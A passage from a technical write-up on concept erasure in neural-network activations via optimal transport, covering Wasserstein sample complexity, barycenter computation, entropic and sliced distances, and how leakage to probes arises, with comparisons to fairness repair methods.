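Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that when a distribution has a density in $d > 4$ dimensions, the $W_2$ distance between it and a sample of $n$ points shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, so the squared distance shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$. They assume a bounded space, and *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) extends the upper bounds to unbounded spaces. Activations in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so at this rate halving the squared error takes $2^{384}$ times as much data, a factor of about $4\times10^{115}$.

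A uniform distribution over a ball of radius 1 shows why. A smaller ball of radius $r$ around a sample point covers at most a share $r^d$ of the volume, so at most $n r^d$ of the mass lies within $r$ of any sample point. Every coupling has to move each piece of mass at least as far as the nearest sample point. Integrating over $r$ gives

$$W_2(P,\hat P_n)^2\ \ge\ n^{-2/d}\,\operatorname{Var}(X),$$

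where $\hat P_n$ is the sample and $\operatorname{Var}(X)$ is the total variance. A single point at the centre of the ball has a squared distance of exactly $\operatorname{Var}(X)$. For a million points in 768 dimensions, the bound is still 96% of that, even if the points are in the best possible positions.

A cleverer estimator does not escape this rate. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, prove that without further assumptions, no estimate of the optimal map can guarantee an expected squared error better than order $n^{-2/d}$. (Sliced distances, which compare one-dimensional projections, avoid the problem at the price of a weaker comparison.)

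The sampling error also distorts the edit budget. Suppose class 0 and class 1 are each a sample of 1,000 activations from the same standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions. The true minimum cost $V$ is then zero, because there is nothing to erase. But the squared distance between two independent activations averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of only about 78, and even the best pairing of the two samples has a mean squared distance above 1,300. The estimate of $V$ is a quarter of that distance, or more than 40% of the total variance.

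Comparing an eraser's edit cost with this overestimate of $V$ would lead us to reject the correct eraser, which in this example changes nothing. The Gaussian lower bound on $V$ is much more stable. With 100,000 activations per class, its spurious value here is about 0.1% of the total variance.

### Assumptions that make estimation easier

Smoothness is one such assumption. If the optimal map has about $\alpha$ bounded derivatives, Hütter and Rigollet show that the best achievable squared error falls like $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha-2+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The table shows how much extra data it takes to halve the error when $d=768$.

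| Bounded derivatives of the map | Factor by which the data must grow |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{384}$ |
| 2 | $2^{192.5}$ |
| 10 | about 700 billion |
| 100 | about 28 |
| No limit | 2 |

Smoothness therefore helps a lot only when the map is extremely smooth. The theorem also requires the source density to stay between two positive constants on a bounded, connected region, and the map's derivative to stay within similar limits. Activations that form separate clusters with empty space between them violate the first condition. Hütter and Rigollet implement a version of their optimal estimator in low dimensions. In higher dimensions, they use a simpler method that smooths the matching between two samples.

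For a two-valued concept, estimates of the optimal maps between the two classes are enough to build the eraser. The eraser moves class 0 only a fraction $p_1$ of the way to class 1, so its squared error on class 0 is $p_1^2$ times that of the estimated map.

Activations may also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Weed and Bach prove that the rate then depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension $k$. Halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as much data for $k=20$ and about a million times as much for $k=40$. If the data lie close to the surface but not exactly on it, the faster rate lasts until the sample is large enough to resolve their spread around the surface.

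Tight clusters help even more. If the data lie in $m$ small balls, the squared error at first falls like $\sqrt{m/n}$ in any dimension, so quadrupling the data halves it. For data of diameter 1, the constant in this bound is 84, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 7,000 points per cluster. By then it applies only if the radius of each cluster is below about 5% of the overall diameter.

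Nearest-neighbour estimates of the intrinsic dimension of transformer activations are usually in the tens, far below the number of entries in the activation vector. The exact dimension is zero, because texts are discrete and give isolated points, but this would speed up estimation only if the sample already contained most possible texts. At practical sample sizes, a dimension estimate describes the data only at the scale of the gaps between neighbouring samples. This is enough for estimating a Wasserstein distance, because directions in which the data vary little barely affect it. It is less reassuring for leakage, because a probe can magnify such a direction and use any class difference that remains there.

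A third possibility is that the concept affects only a few directions. We can split the activation into a part $U$ with $k$ entries and a remainder $W$. If $W$ has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of $U$ within each class, the optimal eraser edits $U$ and leaves $W$ unchanged, so the relevant dimension is $k$. It is not enough for $U$ to contain all the information about the concept, because if $W$ includes a noisy copy of $U$, a probe can recover the concept from that copy after the edit.

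### Matched samples and new activations

The simplest estimate of the transport is the optimal matching between two samples. Hütter and Rigollet point out that this matching does not map activations outside the sample. *Estimating Barycenters of Distributions with Neural Optimal Transport* (Kolesov, Mokrov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes discrete solvers, which handle only the points in the dataset, from continuous solvers, which accept new points.

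An obvious way to extend the eraser to new activations fails badly on the two samples from the same Gaussian. On the training data, the eraser moves both members of each matched pair to their midpoint, so the edited samples coincide and no probe can tell them apart. Suppose it edits a new activation by copying the shift of the nearest training activation in the same class. In 768 dimensions, the nearest one is almost as far away as any other, so the copied shift is close to a random vector of length about 18 or 19.

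The shifts in class 1 are the negatives of those in class 0. Activations vary by only about 1 in any direction, so a probe built with the 1,000 shifts can identify which one the eraser applied, and therefore the class, for practically every new input. Before the edit, no probe could do better than chance. Perfect erasure on the training data is therefore no evidence of erasure on new data, and a labelled eraser needs to be tested on activations that were not used to fit it.

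### Barycenters of many classes

With two classes, finding the barycenter of the samples requires solving only one transport problem, which linear programming can do in polynomial time. With more classes, the exact method involves every possible group of one point from each class, which means $10^{18}$ groups for six classes with 1,000 activations each.

Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, prove that such growth is unavoidable in general if P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no algorithm computes the minimum cost in time polynomial in the number of classes, the sample size and the dimension together. Under a slightly stronger standard assumption, the same holds for approximating the cost to a chosen accuracy, even with a randomised algorithm.

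Their proof starts from the problem of finding $k$ nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. Each node becomes a vector with one entry per link, equal to 1 if the link touches the node and 0 otherwise. The inner product of two different nodes' vectors is then 1 if the nodes are linked and 0 if they are not. The proof then makes $k$ copies of this set of points, one per class. Choosing one point from each class so that the points are as close together as possible amounts to finding $k$ mutually linked nodes. The full construction also prevents choosing the same node twice. An efficient barycenter algorithm would therefore make this search efficient too.

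For fixed dimension $d$, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the running time of the known algorithm grows like $(nk)^d$ for $k$ classes of $n$ points. Restricting the barycenter to a grid does not help either, since even two grid values per entry give $2^{768}$ grid points. Restricting it to the sampled activations takes polynomial time and at most doubles the minimum cost, though some inputs reach that factor of two.

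These are worst-case results about finite sets of points. Barycenters of Gaussian classes remain easy to compute in any dimension using the iteration for the target covariance. The hardness result also doesn't apply to a two-valued concept such as binary gender, although the sampling problem still does.

### Entropic regularisation

A common response to both problems is to make the matching less sharp. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the masses of source point $x_i$ and target point $y_j$. Entropic optimal transport finds the plan $P$ that minimises

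$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{a_ib_j}.$$

The second sum is zero if every source point spreads its mass over all the targets in proportion to their masses, and it grows as the plan becomes more selective. The penalty $\varepsilon$ is in squared activation units. Small values give nearly the exact plan, and very large values spread each source point's mass almost equally over all the targets.

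Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, write out the standard method for solving this problem, the Sinkhorn iterations:

1. Compute $E_{ij}=e^{-\|x_i-y_j\|^2/\varepsilon}$ for every pair, and set every $\psi_j$ to 1.
2. Set $\varphi_i=a_i\big/\sum_jE_{ij}\psi_j$, which gives every row of the plan the right total.
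3. Set $\psi_j=b_j\big/\sum_iE_{ij}\varphi_i$, which corrects the columns but disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are right. The plan is $P_{ij}=\varphi_iE_{ij}\psi_j$.

The plan is unique. Each round takes about $n^2$ simple operations, which run well on a graphics processor, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ generally require more rounds.

This plan splits the mass of every point. To get a map, the usual approach is to send each source point to the average of its destinations:

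$$T_\varepsilon(x)=\frac{\sum_j\psi_j\,e^{-\|x-y_j\|^2/\varepsilon}\,y_j}{\sum_j\psi_j\,e^{-\|x-y_j\|^2/\varepsilon}}.$$

The formula works for any $x$, so it also provides a map for new activations. But averaging causes a new problem.

### Why averaging leaves a leak

Suppose a class on the line has the distribution $N(m,s^2)$ and the barycenter is $N(\bar m,t^2)$. The entropic plan between them is a joint Gaussian with some covariance $c$. Increasing $c$ lowers the transport cost, $(m-\bar m)^2+s^2+t^2-2c$, but raises the penalty, $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\log\bigl(1-c^2/(s^2t^2)\bigr)$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

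$$c=\sqrt{s^2t^2+\varepsilon^2/16}-\varepsilon/4,\qquad T_\varepsilon(x)=\bar m+\frac{c}{s^2}(x-m).$$

After the edit, the class has a standard deviation of $c/s$, which is always less than the target's $t$ because averaging destinations reduces their spread. The shortfall depends on $s$, so it differs between classes.

The table uses the earlier example of two equally common classes, $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,9)$, whose barycenter is $N(1,4)$. The eraser is given all three distributions exactly, so averaging is the only source of error.

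| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation, class 0 | Standard deviation, class 1 | Edit cost | Best probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.69 | 1.88 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 73% |

With $\varepsilon=40$, the eraser's transport cost is more than twice the minimum for complete erasure, yet it erases very little of the concept. Both classes have nearly collapsed onto the point 1, but class 1 is still almost three times as spread out as class 0, and a probe can undo the change of scale. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, the ratio of the standard deviations returns to 3, and the best probe's accuracy approaches 74%, the same as when only the means are matched.

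The leak comes from the averaging, because the plan sends every class exactly to the target. A randomised eraser that draws one destination from the plan erases the concept completely for any $\varepsilon$, provided that the plan and target are exact. At $\varepsilon=4$ its edit cost is 3.68, compared with 1.88 for the averaged map and 2 for the exact eraser. Averaging also caused the leak in the Adult Income experiment.

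### Choosing the penalty in high dimensions

Regularisation makes the transport cost easier to estimate. Genevay and colleagues proved in 2019 that for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the sampling error of the penalised cost falls like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. Mena and Niles-Weed then improved the constants and extended the result to unbounded distributions. But the constant in the first result grows at least like $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In 768 dimensions, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the error bound by $2^{384}$, so shrinking $\varepsilon$ to remove the bias makes the bound grow exponentially with dimension again.

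The two samples from the same Gaussian show the conflict at a realistic sample size. The squared distances from any one activation to the points of the other sample average about 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 68. The Sinkhorn weights depend on the differences between these squared distances, divided by $\varepsilon$.

If $\varepsilon$ is 5% of the mean squared distance, or 77, the differences in distance are too small relative to $\varepsilon$ to matter much, and the map averages over several hundred of the 1,000 target points. The edited activations keep less than 1% of the original variance, although the correct map for identical classes would leave every activation unchanged.

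Reducing the bias requires an $\varepsilon$ well below 1, the variance of a single entry. With exact distributions, the averaged map keeps 41% of each entry's standard deviation at $\varepsilon=4$ and 90% at $\varepsilon=0.4$. But at $\varepsilon=0.4$, typical differences in squared distance change the weights by factors of $e^{100}$ or more, so nearly all the weight goes to a single target point. The plan is then a one-to-one matching again and fails on new inputs in the same way. Both problems already occur at $\varepsilon=4$, where the map mostly selects single points and would shrink each entry's standard deviation by more than half even with unlimited data.

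Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their distances are less concentrated than in this example and the conflict is milder. The conflict remains whenever the spread of squared distances is much larger than the variance along the directions that carry the concept.

### Debiased versions

The penalty distorts the target as well as the map. If two classes both have the distribution $N(0,\sigma^2)$, minimising the penalised cost gives a barycenter with variance $\sigma^2-\varepsilon/2$, or a single point once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\sigma^2$. In versions of the problem that use the plain entropy of the plan as the penalty, the variance is instead $\sigma^2+\varepsilon/2$. *Optimal Transport Barycenter via Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Kim, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect in images, where entropic barycenters look blurred.

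The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting the cost that the penalty creates when a distribution is compared with itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ is the penalised minimum. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are equal. Chen, Neufeld and Xiang (2025), in *Provably Convergent Stochastic Fixed-Point Algorithm for Free-Support Wasserstein Barycenter*, also discuss a doubly regularised barycenter, which Lénaïc Chizat proposed. It adds a second penalty that favours a more spread-out barycenter, to offset the shrinkage from the first.

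In the two-Gaussian example at $\varepsilon=4$, the exact barycenter has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1.46 for the ordinary entropic barycenter, 2.02 for the barycenter under the Sinkhorn divergence, and 2.07 for the doubly regularised one if the second penalty is half the first. The Sinkhorn divergence and double regularisation both work well here, but they correct only the target. The averaged map that sends each class to the target still shrinks the classes by different amounts.

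One can correct the map in a similar way. The entropic map from a class to itself should leave every activation in place, so any movement it produces is bias. The eraser can subtract that movement from the map to the barycenter. With the exact barycenter as the target and $\varepsilon=4$, the edited classes have standard deviations of 1.82 and 2.01. The best probe's accuracy falls from 58% to 52%, so the leak is smaller but still present.

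### Solvers and known answers

Neural solvers learn maps that can be applied to new inputs. The method of Kolesov and colleagues trains two networks per class. One moves the points of the class, and the other assigns a score to every possible destination. Training adjusts the first network to reach high scores with short moves, and adjusts the second to lower the scores where the class's points land. The weighted scores of all the classes must add up to zero at every point, so lowering the score for one class raises it for the others and draws their points there. This constraint also removes the need for a separate model of the barycenter.

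Gaussians are one of the few test cases for such solvers with a known answer, and the table shows the results for them. The error is the mean squared difference between the learned and exact maps, as a percentage of the barycenter's variance. EgBary is a neural solver with an entropic penalty, which was kept small in these tests, and WIN is an earlier neural solver without one.

| Solver | 2 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
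|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolesov and colleagues | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| EgBary | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.84% |
| WIN | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.75% |

Even errors this small can leave noticeable leakage. Suppose the barycenter is a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions, and the maps for two equally common classes miss it by constant shifts in opposite directions. A probe can then reach 59% accuracy when the error is 0.08%, and 77% when it is 0.84%. Other kinds of error with the same percentage may cause more or less leakage.

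Errors are much larger on images. One benchmark uses three distributions of altered face photographs with a known barycenter and known maps. Each photograph has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. Kolesov and colleagues tested a version of their solver that produces its output through a pretrained image generator with a 512-dimensional input. For two of the three distributions, its error was 21% of the variance, while EgBary's was between 31% and 46%, depending on how long its sampling procedure ran. However, EgBary's images matched the distribution of real faces more closely on a standard measure. A solver can therefore match the target distribution more closely while moving individual inputs to the wrong places, which for an eraser would mean an unnecessarily large edit.

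Montesuma and colleagues estimate the barycenter without training networks. Their solver starts from random points. At each step, it draws a small batch from every class, computes entropic plans between the batches and the current points, and moves the points to lower the total cost. It was 2 to 50 times faster than an older discrete solver, which ran out of memory above 16,384 barycenter points.

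Their test with a known barycenter uses a spiral-shaped distribution called a Swiss roll. Their solver and an older discrete one came closer to the true barycenter than three neural solvers did. They also computed barycenters of embeddings with 128 to 2,048 dimensions, from images, brain recordings and a chemical process, and used them to help train classifiers, which they tested on data from a new source. Their solver did best among the barycenter methods on all five benchmarks, but classification accuracy does not measure how close a computed barycenter is to the true one. The solver outputs a set of points, so an eraser would still need a way to map new activations onto them.

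Other recent solvers offer stronger guarantees in narrower settings. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues computes barycenters without an entropic penalty, on grids as fine as 1,024 by 1,024, but is mainly limited to two or three dimensions. Chen and colleagues adapt the fixed-point iteration behind the Gaussian target covariance to other distributions, using a modified entropic estimator to estimate the optimal maps from samples in each round. They prove that the iteration converges to a fixed point if the class distributions are regular enough and the estimation errors are controlled. If there is only one fixed point, it is the barycenter. In high dimensions, controlling those errors is again the problem of estimating an optimal map from samples. Chen and colleagues also show how to construct test distributions with irregular shapes and an approximately known barycenter, which can be used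 to measure a solver's error on something harder than Gaussians.

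## What sliced distances miss in high dimensions

In one dimension, optimal transport requires only sorting, and a modest sample is enough to estimate it. Sliced distances bring these advantages to high dimensions by replacing one hard transport problem with many one-dimensional ones. But a sliced distance can be almost zero even when a probe can easily predict the concept.

### One line at a time

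Let $\theta$ be a vector of length 1 that points in a uniformly random direction, and let $P^\theta$ be the distribution of $\theta\cdot x$ when $x$ follows $P$. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the squared one-dimensional distances:

$$SW_2(P,Q)^2=\mathbb{E}_\theta\,W_2(P^\theta,Q^\theta)^2 .$$

To estimate the sliced distance, one draws $L$ random directions, projects both samples onto each, matches the projected values in order, and averages the squared differences. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, this takes time of order $L(dn+n\log n)$, according to Nguyen (2025) in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*. Exact transport takes order $n^3\log n$ at best, according to *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (2026). The sampling error of the sliced distance shrinks at a rate independent of the dimension, and the error from using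 only $L$ directions falls as $1/\sqrt L$.

The sliced distance between two exact distributions is zero only if they are the same, because a distribution's projections onto all lines determine its Fourier transform, which determines the distribution. An eraser that reduced the sliced distance between the classes to exactly zero would therefore achieve complete erasure. This guarantee does not cover distances that are small but not zero.

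### How a gap gets diluted

Projecting a displacement onto a random line divides its mean squared length by $d$, so $SW_2^2$ is at most $W_2^2/d$. *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) proves that a difference $m$ between the means contributes exactly $\|m\|^2/d$ to $SW_2^2$.

Suppose the class means are 3 apart along one direction in 4,096 dimensions. This gap contributes $9/4096$, or about 0.0022, to the squared sliced distance. If both classes are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, a probe along the direction of the gap is still correct 93% of the time. Random slices rarely come near that direction, and the cosine of the angle between a slice and the gap exceeds 0.05 in absolute value only about once in 700 draws.

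Multiplying by $d$ would restore the 9, so the dilution only rescales differences in means. Other differences shrink much faster. In each row of the table, the classes differ only as described, and all remaining entries are independent standard Gaussians.

| Difference between the classes | $W_2^2$ | $SW_2^2$ for $d=4096$ | Best probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 3 apart in one entry | 9 | 0.0022 | 93% |
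| Standard deviations of 1 and 3 in one entry | 4 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 74% |
| Correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 between two entries | 1.6 | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | 80% |
| One entry is 1 or −1 in one class and a standard Gaussian in the other | 0.40 | $1.5\times10^{-14}$ | 100% |

Sampling noise easily hides values this small. With 1,000 activations per class, chance differences between the sample means add about 0.002 to the estimate, nearly as much as the true gap in the first row. Subtracting the expected noise still leaves random variation about 15 times as large as the value in the second row.

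### Why most slices look Gaussian

A random projection is a weighted sum of thousands of entries. If no few of them dominate and they depend only weakly on one another, the sum is close to Gaussian whatever the entries look like individually. Nadjahi and colleagues use this to approximate the sliced distance without drawing any directions:

$$SW_2(P,Q)^2\approx\frac1d\Bigl[\|m_P-m_Q\|^2+(s_P-s_Q)^2\Bigr],$$

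where $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the means and $s_P^2$ and $s_Q^2$ are the total variances. In a test with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the formula took 0.02 seconds, while 5,000 random slices took more than 8 seconds and were less accurate.

The formula is useful for estimating the distance, but it also shows that the distance depends on the total variance of each class and not on how that variance is divided among directions. An eraser that matched only the means and total variances would bring the formula to zero but leave the last two rows of the table unchanged.

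Nadjahi and colleagues warn that weak dependence may not hold for real data. If a few directions account for most of the variance, they dominate nearly every slice, and the slices may not be close to Gaussian. A concept in a low-variance direction is then even harder to detect.

### What a small sliced distance guarantees

Nicolas Bonnotte proved in 2013 that a small sliced distance does limit the full distance. For distributions inside a ball of radius $R$, the unsquared versions satisfy

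$$W_1\ \le\ C_d\,R^{\,d/(d+1)}\,SW_1^{\,1/(d+1)} ,$$

where $C_d$ depends only on the dimension. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, report that Carlier and colleagues recently improved the exponent to $1/d$ and showed that this is the best possible. Even with the better exponent, halving the bound on $W_1$ in 4,096 dimensions requires dividing the sliced distance by $2^{4096}$, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

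A better bound holds for Gaussians. Thurin, Boyer and Nadjahi (2026), in *Convergence Rates for Distribution Matching with Sliced Optimal Transport*, prove that if two centred Gaussians have covariances with the same axes, $W_2^2$ is at most $d(d+2)M/m$ times $SW_2^2$, where $M$ and $m$ are the largest and smallest variances. The ratio $W_2^2/SW_2^2$ can indeed grow with $d^2$. In the second row of the table, it is $d(d+2)/12$, or about 1.4 million.

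### Searching for the worst line

*Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the average over directions with the maximum. In the paper's example, gradient descent tries to bring together two Gaussians that differ only in their means. This is very slow with random slices but fast with a single slice along the difference between the means. For the four rows of the table, the squared max-sliced distances are 9, 4, 0.8 and 0.40, without the dilution caused by averaging over directions.

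An eraser can be trained against an adversarial linear probe, which, like the worst slice, is fitted to find one direction that separates the classes. Once the class means are equal, a linear probe trained on a convex loss can't beat a constant prediction, but the worst slice can still detect a difference because it compares the whole distributions along its line. For example, the disk and the ring have the same mean, but the squared distance between their projections is about 0.86 on every line.

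Finding the worst line is difficult, so Deshpande and colleagues approximate it by training a network to tell the two distributions apart and using the weights of its final logistic layer as the direction. Applied directly to fixed activations, this method would be an ordinary linear probe, which fails in exactly the cases where the max-sliced distance would be useful. Their network avoids this by learning nonlinear features below the final layer, which makes it a nonlinear adversarial probe.

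The search can also overfit. For two samples of 1,000 activations from the same standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto the line through the sample means already gives a squared distance of about 8.2, close to the 9 for the real gap. As with any probe, the direction therefore has to be chosen on one part of the data and the distance measured on another.

Even the exact worst slice can miss a large difference. Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that the best possible exponent for bounding $W_1$ by the max-sliced distance is $2/(d+2)$. Their construction starts with a pair of distributions that differ only along one thin direction and are wide in all the others, so projecting onto any other line blurs the difference. They then combine many such pairs, with thin directions spread over the sphere, so that every line shows only a few of the differences clearly. They describe both sliced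 distances as exponentially coarser than the full distance as the dimension grows.

A compromise is to draw random slices but favour the informative ones. *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (Tran, Bai and colleagues, 2024) defends ordinary slicing, objecting that these methods add computation, can be unstable, and often no longer define a true distance. If the data occupy a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, $SW_2^2$ is $k/d$ times its value within that subspace, so a higher learning rate makes up for the empty dimensions. With a tuned learning rate, ordinary slicing was competitive with the more complex methods in colour transfer and image generation. But rescaling does not help with a concept that occupies only one of the $k$ directions, because it magnifies everything else by the same factor.

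### Subspaces instead of lines

Paty and Cuturi (2019), in *Subspace Robust Wasserstein Distances*, project onto $k$ dimensions at once. Finding the subspace with the largest transport cost is hard, so they reverse the order and look for the coupling whose cost is lowest in its own worst subspace:

$$S_k(P,Q)^2=\min_\pi\ \sum_{l=1}^k\lambda_l(V_\pi),\qquad V_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(x-y)(x-y)^\top\bigr].$$

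Here $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $V_\pi$ from the largest down. With $k=d$ this is ordinary transport, and in general

$$\frac kd\,W_2^2\ \le\ S_k^2\ \le\ W_2^2 .$$

If the concept affects only $k$ entries, and the rest are independent of them with the same distribution in both classes, then $S_k$ equals $W_2$. $S_k$ can also help estimate how many directions matter. In one test, two distributions differed along 2, 4, 7 or 10 directions. With only 100 points from each distribution, $S_k^2$ began to grow more slowly once $k$ reached that number.

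Computing the subspace robust distance requires solving a series of entropic transport problems, each followed by an eigendecomposition, and in Paty and Cuturi's tests the running time grew with the square of the dimension. Like $W_2$, the distance also converges slowly as the sample grows, because the lower bound makes the squared distance between a distribution and its own sample at least $k/d$ times the squared $W_2$ distance. *Convergence rate of empirical measures in the subspace robust Wasserstein distance* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the harder version, with the subspace chosen first, handled moderate to high noise better but discriminated less well.

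### Transport slice by slice

A sliced distance gives no map, but Pitié and colleagues had already proposed a way to build one from slices in 2007:

1. Choose $d$ perpendicular directions at random.
2. Along each direction, find the one-dimensional optimal map from the current distribution to the target.
3. Move every point by all $d$ displacements together.
4. Repeat with new directions.

After each round, the two distributions have the same projections onto the $d$ chosen lines, but usually not onto others. The unit-by-unit steering maps of Rodríguez and colleagues resemble a single round that uses the coordinate axes as directions, so they miss differences in correlation between units.

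Nguyen notes that the procedure converges to the target if the target is Gaussian. Thurin and colleagues treat a version with shrinking steps as stochastic gradient descent on the sliced distance. They prove a rate of convergence for Gaussian sources when the target is a standard Gaussian. The constants in this rate grow polynomially with the dimension, and in tests with 5 to 100 dimensions, convergence slowed as the dimension rose.

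Convergence can fail for other targets. Cozzi and Santambrogio (2024), in *Long-Time Asymptotics of the Sliced-Wasserstein Flow*, study a continuous version that averages over all directions. If the source is the two points $(\pm1,0)$ and the target is $(0,\pm\pi/2)$, the displacements cancel and the source never moves, so two classes in these positions would stay perfectly distinguishable.

Matching the distributions does not guarantee a minimal edit either, because a chain of optimal maps can contain a rotation. Suppose the source is a Gaussian in the plane with mean zero and independent coordinates of variances 9 and 1, and the target is the standard Gaussian. The optimal map divides the first coordinate by 3, at a transport cost of 4. If the first round instead uses axes turned by 30 degrees, and the second uses the principal axes of the result, the two rounds still reach the target exactly.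 But the combined map is the optimal map followed by a rotation of about 5 degrees, and its transport cost is 4.04.

The excess is small here, and early numerical work also found the slice-by-slice map close to optimal. Cozzi and Santambrogio prove that the limit of the continuous version is not always optimal, but do not bound the excess.

If an eraser uses a suboptimal but invertible map from one class onto the other, the edit is larger but causes no leakage, because moving each matched pair to its weighted mean still makes the classes identical. With two equally common classes, the edit cost in the example would be 1.01 instead of 1. The one-dimensional maps also apply to new activations. Leakage comes from the mismatch left after a finite number of rounds, and a small sliced distance puts no useful limit on that mismatch.

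*Efficient Transferable Optimal Transport via Min-Sliced Transport Plans* (2025) learns one projection, sorts both samples along it, and uses the resulting matching in the full space. This matching is a coupling, so its transport cost is an upper bound on $W_2^2$ between the samples, while $d\cdot SW_2^2$ is a lower bound. The learned projection can be reused for similar pairs of distributions.

### Use in erasure and fair representations

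There is little evidence on how well sliced distances work for erasure. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) trains a network to compress each input to two numbers, using a sliced penalty with 50 directions to bring the groups together. Dilution hardly arises in two dimensions. The paper also evaluates the result by the accuracy and disparate impact of a logistic regression, which is a weak test for nonlinear leakage.

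*Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (2023) experimentally compares using one worst-case direction with using several, though it maximises mutual information instead of a Wasserstein distance. The experiment uses data on US census tracts, and the aim is to predict the share of children in poverty from a representation that is independent of the share of women. The table gives the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any functions of the two variables can reach.

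| Method | With the share of women | With child poverty |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.795 | 0.949 |
| Slice, an earlier method | 0.116 | 0.967 |
| Worst single direction | 0.220 | 0.955 |
| Worst 2-dimensional projection | 0.099 | 0.958 |
| Worst 6-dimensional projection | 0.026 | 0.957 |

Six directions left far less dependence than one, and the extra directions barely reduced utility. With seven, dependence rose again, to 0.047.

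Recent nonlinear erasers mostly compare distributions without sliced distances. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the class-conditional distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of kernel features, and *KINDER* (2026) uses a kernel measure of independence. Fairness research usually applies optimal transport to a single predicted number. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) notes that earlier work on demographic parity uses one-dimensional barycenters, which don't require slicing.

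## What fairness research shows about transport to a barycenter

Fairness researchers have worked for a decade on a problem with the same mathematics as concept erasure. A protected attribute, such as race or gender, takes the place of the concept label, and demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of it. The fairness methods work well on single scores, but there is much less evidence that they work on data with many features.

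Leaving the attribute out of the data does not achieve parity, because other features reveal it. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, trained models on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be re-arrested within two years of release. Race was not an input, yet the predicted risks differed drastically between racial groups.

### Repairing one feature at a time

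*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) repairs each numerical feature separately. It finds a person's rank within their own group, then replaces their value with the median, across groups, of the values at that rank. In the paper's example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get a repaired score of 625.

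With two groups, the median is the midpoint, so the target is the equal-weight barycenter of the feature. With more groups, the target minimises the sum of transport distances rather than squared distances, so it can differ from the barycenter. In both cases, the transported feature has the same distribution in every group, and people keep their order within their group.

This guarantee applies only to each feature separately. In the earlier example of two units with a correlation of 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, quantile repair changes nothing, and a probe still identifies the class 79.5% of the time.

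The paper's own tests could not reveal this problem. The researchers trained three classifiers to predict the protected attribute, an early use of probes. Two of them, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, were linear with convex losses, so equal group means are enough to make them fail. The third, Gaussian naive Bayes, treats the features as independent within each group, so it uses only the one-feature distributions that the repair equalises. On the Adult Income data, naive Bayes fell to chance at predicting gender.

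Full repair reduced utility by different amounts, as measured by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes). On Adult Income, full repair for gender lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit dataset, full repair for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is chance level.

Johndrow and Lum handle the joint distribution by repairing the features in sequence. They rank each value among people who share the same group and the same repaired values of all earlier features, then replace it with the value at that rank in the whole population:

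$$\tilde x_j=F_j^{-1}\bigl(F_j(x_j\mid z,\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_{j-1})\bigr).$$

A continuous feature's rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the group and the earlier features are. The repaired features are therefore jointly independent of the group. They also become independent of one another, which erasure does not require.

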